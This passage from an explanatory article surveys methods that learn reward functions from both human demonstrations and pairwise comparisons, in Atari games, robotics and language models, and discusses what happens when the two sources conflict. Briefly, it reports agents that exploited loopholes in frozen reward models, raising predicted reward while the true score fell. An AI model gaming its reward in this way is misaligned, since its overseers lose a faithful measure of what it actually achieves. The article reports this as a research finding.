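This was only partly joint inference, because the demonstrations mainly trained the agent directly, through an imitation term that stayed in the loss throughout. The term held agents back when the expert was poor. In the racing game Enduro, where the expert averaged 641 points, agents trained only on comparisons reached about 1,600, while those that also used demonstrations reached about 1,200. Phasing out the imitation term raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

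One version also trained the reward model on the demonstrations, by pairing the expert's clips with the agent's early clips and labeling the expert's as better. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore. It hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the strong tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested optimising a fixed reward by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In three games, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score fell. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this, because raters could mark down such behaviour as it appeared.

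### Teaching robots

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a robotics method that follows the Bayesian formula more closely. DemPref assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. It uses demonstrations to form a rough first belief about the weights, then refines that belief with comparisons.

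The researchers set κ_D to 0.1 and κ_C to 5. With that 50-fold ratio, two net votes would outweigh 80 net demonstrations in the F/S example. The difference in influence is smaller for a robot, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible movements and so carries more information than a choice between two of them.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons produced as accurate an estimate of the reward as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. On a robot-arm task where good demonstrations are hard to give, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, because the extra demonstrations made the initial estimate less accurate while giving it more certainty. In a study with 15 people, many of whom had struggled to control the arm, participants preferred a robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons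 to one trained on five demonstrations.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the method, includes a proof that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting comparisons first. The order doesn't affect what a fixed dataset implies, so the gain comes from using the demonstrations to choose better questions. The proof assumes that questions picked one at a time form the best sequence, which isn't guaranteed when there is more than one question. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative early on and comparisons were more informative later, which supports the same order.

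### One reward model for a language model

Chenliang Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, using an algorithm that alternates between two steps.

1. Improve the language model by reinforcement learning on the current reward, with a KL penalty.
2. Update the reward model to raise the reward of demonstrations relative to the model's own answers, and of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

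The model's own answers in the second step stand in for the sum over all possible texts, which is far too large to compute.

The paper also compares the ideal results of joint and separate training on a small set of answers. Separate training adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from the comparisons. Joint training pools the two datasets. With two answers, equal reliability and no reference model in the joint method, the result is

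share of S = (demonstrations of S + votes for S) / (demonstrations + votes)

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Share of S, separate | Share of S, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 100 | 100 | 25% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 25% | 74% |

Chenliang Li and colleagues argue that pooling demonstrations and preferences is more robust because the larger dataset dominates. That is sensible when the demonstrators and raters have the same taste and their data differ only by chance. When their tastes really differ, pooling favors whichever group the trainer happened to buy more data from.

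Adding a reference model changes the result again. If the language model is tied to the demonstration-trained reference at β = 1 and both losses have equal weight, the joint method gives 18% S. DPO plus an imitation loss, which the paper derives as a special case of its method, gives the same figure. Joint inference is therefore equivalent to adding the losses on this prompt, and any advantage must come from how the shared reward model generalises to other answers.

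In experiments with Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, joint training scored higher than the standard pipeline when judged by a separate reward model, at several ratios of demonstrations to comparisons. It also did better on six benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. But the Pythia demonstrations were 10,000 of the chosen answers in Anthropic's comparisons, so both signals reflected the same kind of judgement. The Pythia results support pooling compatible data but are weak evidence about data that conflict.

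### Demonstrations as a guide to what mattered

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations in a way that avoids most of the conflict. A comparison of two robot clips shows which one a rater prefers, but not which moments made it better. The method finds the distance d from each step in a clip to the most similar step in a demonstration, then gives the step a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), with the weights in each clip summing to 1. With τ = 0.7, the steps of a two-step clip at distances 0 and 0.7 would get weights of 73% and 27%. The reward model then compares the weighted sums of the two clips' rewards.

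The rater's label still determines which clip should score higher, and the demonstration affects only which steps get credit. An equivalent method for F and S would let the raters win however many demonstrations there were.

The table gives success rates averaged over the eight robot-arm tasks in the paper. Each method that used demonstrations had only one.

| Use of the demonstration | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
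|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Imitate it first, then learn from comparisons | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Add pairs in which it beats other behaviour | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| Weight the steps by similarity to it | 62.1% | 68.7% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the method in the third row got worse with more comparisons because its artificial pairs conflicted with the real ones. But the method with no demonstration got worse by about as much, so chance is an equally good explanation. The weighting method's lead is much larger than these changes. It also did better in a test with 200 labels from human annotators, succeeding in 56% and 70% of attempts on two tasks, compared with 2% and 40% for the method that added artificial pairs.

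### Imitation as reward inference

Researchers call the inference of a reward from demonstrations *inverse reinforcement learning*. Jiangnan Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary SFT is a special case of it. In their account, the log-probability of a token is its reward plus the change in V, the value of the text so far:

log π(token) = reward + V(after) − V(before)

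Over a whole answer, the values cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. The log-probability of an answer is therefore its total reward minus a constant. The implied reward of F exceeds that of S by ln 9, or about 2.2. This difference restates as a reward how often demonstrators gave each answer, and adds no evidence about which answer is better.

The researchers use the reward to continue training with reinforcement learning. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the final SFT model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. On four base models and three sets of prompts, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 55% to 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Without the subtraction, which offsets the advantage of short answers, it won 40% to 51%.

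This reward favours whatever the second half of SFT made more likely. If the share of S fell from 30% at the halfway point to 10% at the end, F's reward would be 1.35 higher than S's, and reinforcement learning would push S below 10%. On a prompt where raters disagree with demonstrators, the method would widen the gap between F and S. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise infers a reward for reasoning from demonstrations, without preferences or a checker to correct it.

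### When the reliability is wrong

The rationality parameter describes random mistakes, which average out as data accumulate, so it can't correct a consistent bias. A smaller κ_D reduces the weight of each demonstration, but enough demonstrations will still outweigh the comparisons. At DemPref's ratio, with κ_D = 0.02 and κ_C = 1, more than 3,125 F/S demonstrations outweigh 100 comparisons, and InstructGPT used far more demonstrations than that.

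Such a bias can exist within one person. Palan and colleagues cite a study that found people don't want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves do. Similarly, someone who writes formal answers out of habit may prefer to read short ones, and more examples of their writing would strengthen the wrong conclusion that they want answers like the ones they write.

The assumed set of options can also be wrong. If the demonstrators never considered a short answer, or were not allowed to write one, their formal answers are not evidence of how F compares with S. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of human behaviour may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

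The form of the errors also matters. The formula implies that people almost never choose a much worse option, but real raters also slip or lose concentration. Ibarz and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a label was random, however different the clips were. They observed error rates of 5% to 10% in their human labels. These errors did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

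A trainer can at least check whether one reward fits both sources. The pooled estimate for 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons predicts that both demonstrators and raters will choose S 42.5% of the time. The raters actually chose it 75% of the time and the demonstrators 10%, both more than six standard deviations from the prediction. A mismatch that large is a reason to find out why the groups differ before adjusting κ.

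### When no single reward fits

The human raters in the Atari experiments sometimes wanted something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so an agent could gain by letting the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, unlike the game's score, and the agent became passive. Treating these raters as more reliable would not have brought their preferences closer to the game's score.

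Sometimes two groups share a reward but attend to different parts of it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own rationality parameter. It uses one set of values for ordinary demonstrations and another for demonstrations collected after the robot has asked people to attend to neglected features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also uses per-feature parameters for comparisons and can set a feature's parameter to zero for a particular question. A trainer who knew that demonstrators had ignored length could discount their evidence about length and keep their evidence about accuracy. But without independent evidence of what people noticed, the trainer could explain away any inconvenient data by adjusting these parameters.

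People may also care about several things that they can't reduce to one score. Ibarz and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as impossible to compare, but then discarded those pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use such labels in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* to infer a reward with several dimensions. This makes learning harder. They prove that with several objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss, and their bound on the error includes a term that doesn't vanish.

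A simpler option is to fit one reward to the demonstrators and another to the raters. Each would match its own data, at 10% and 75% S respectively, so the sources would no longer conflict as evidence. The trainer would still have to decide whose reward the model should maximise. Jeon and colleagues describe how to combine different people's preferences ethically as an open problem, and no choice of κ solves it.
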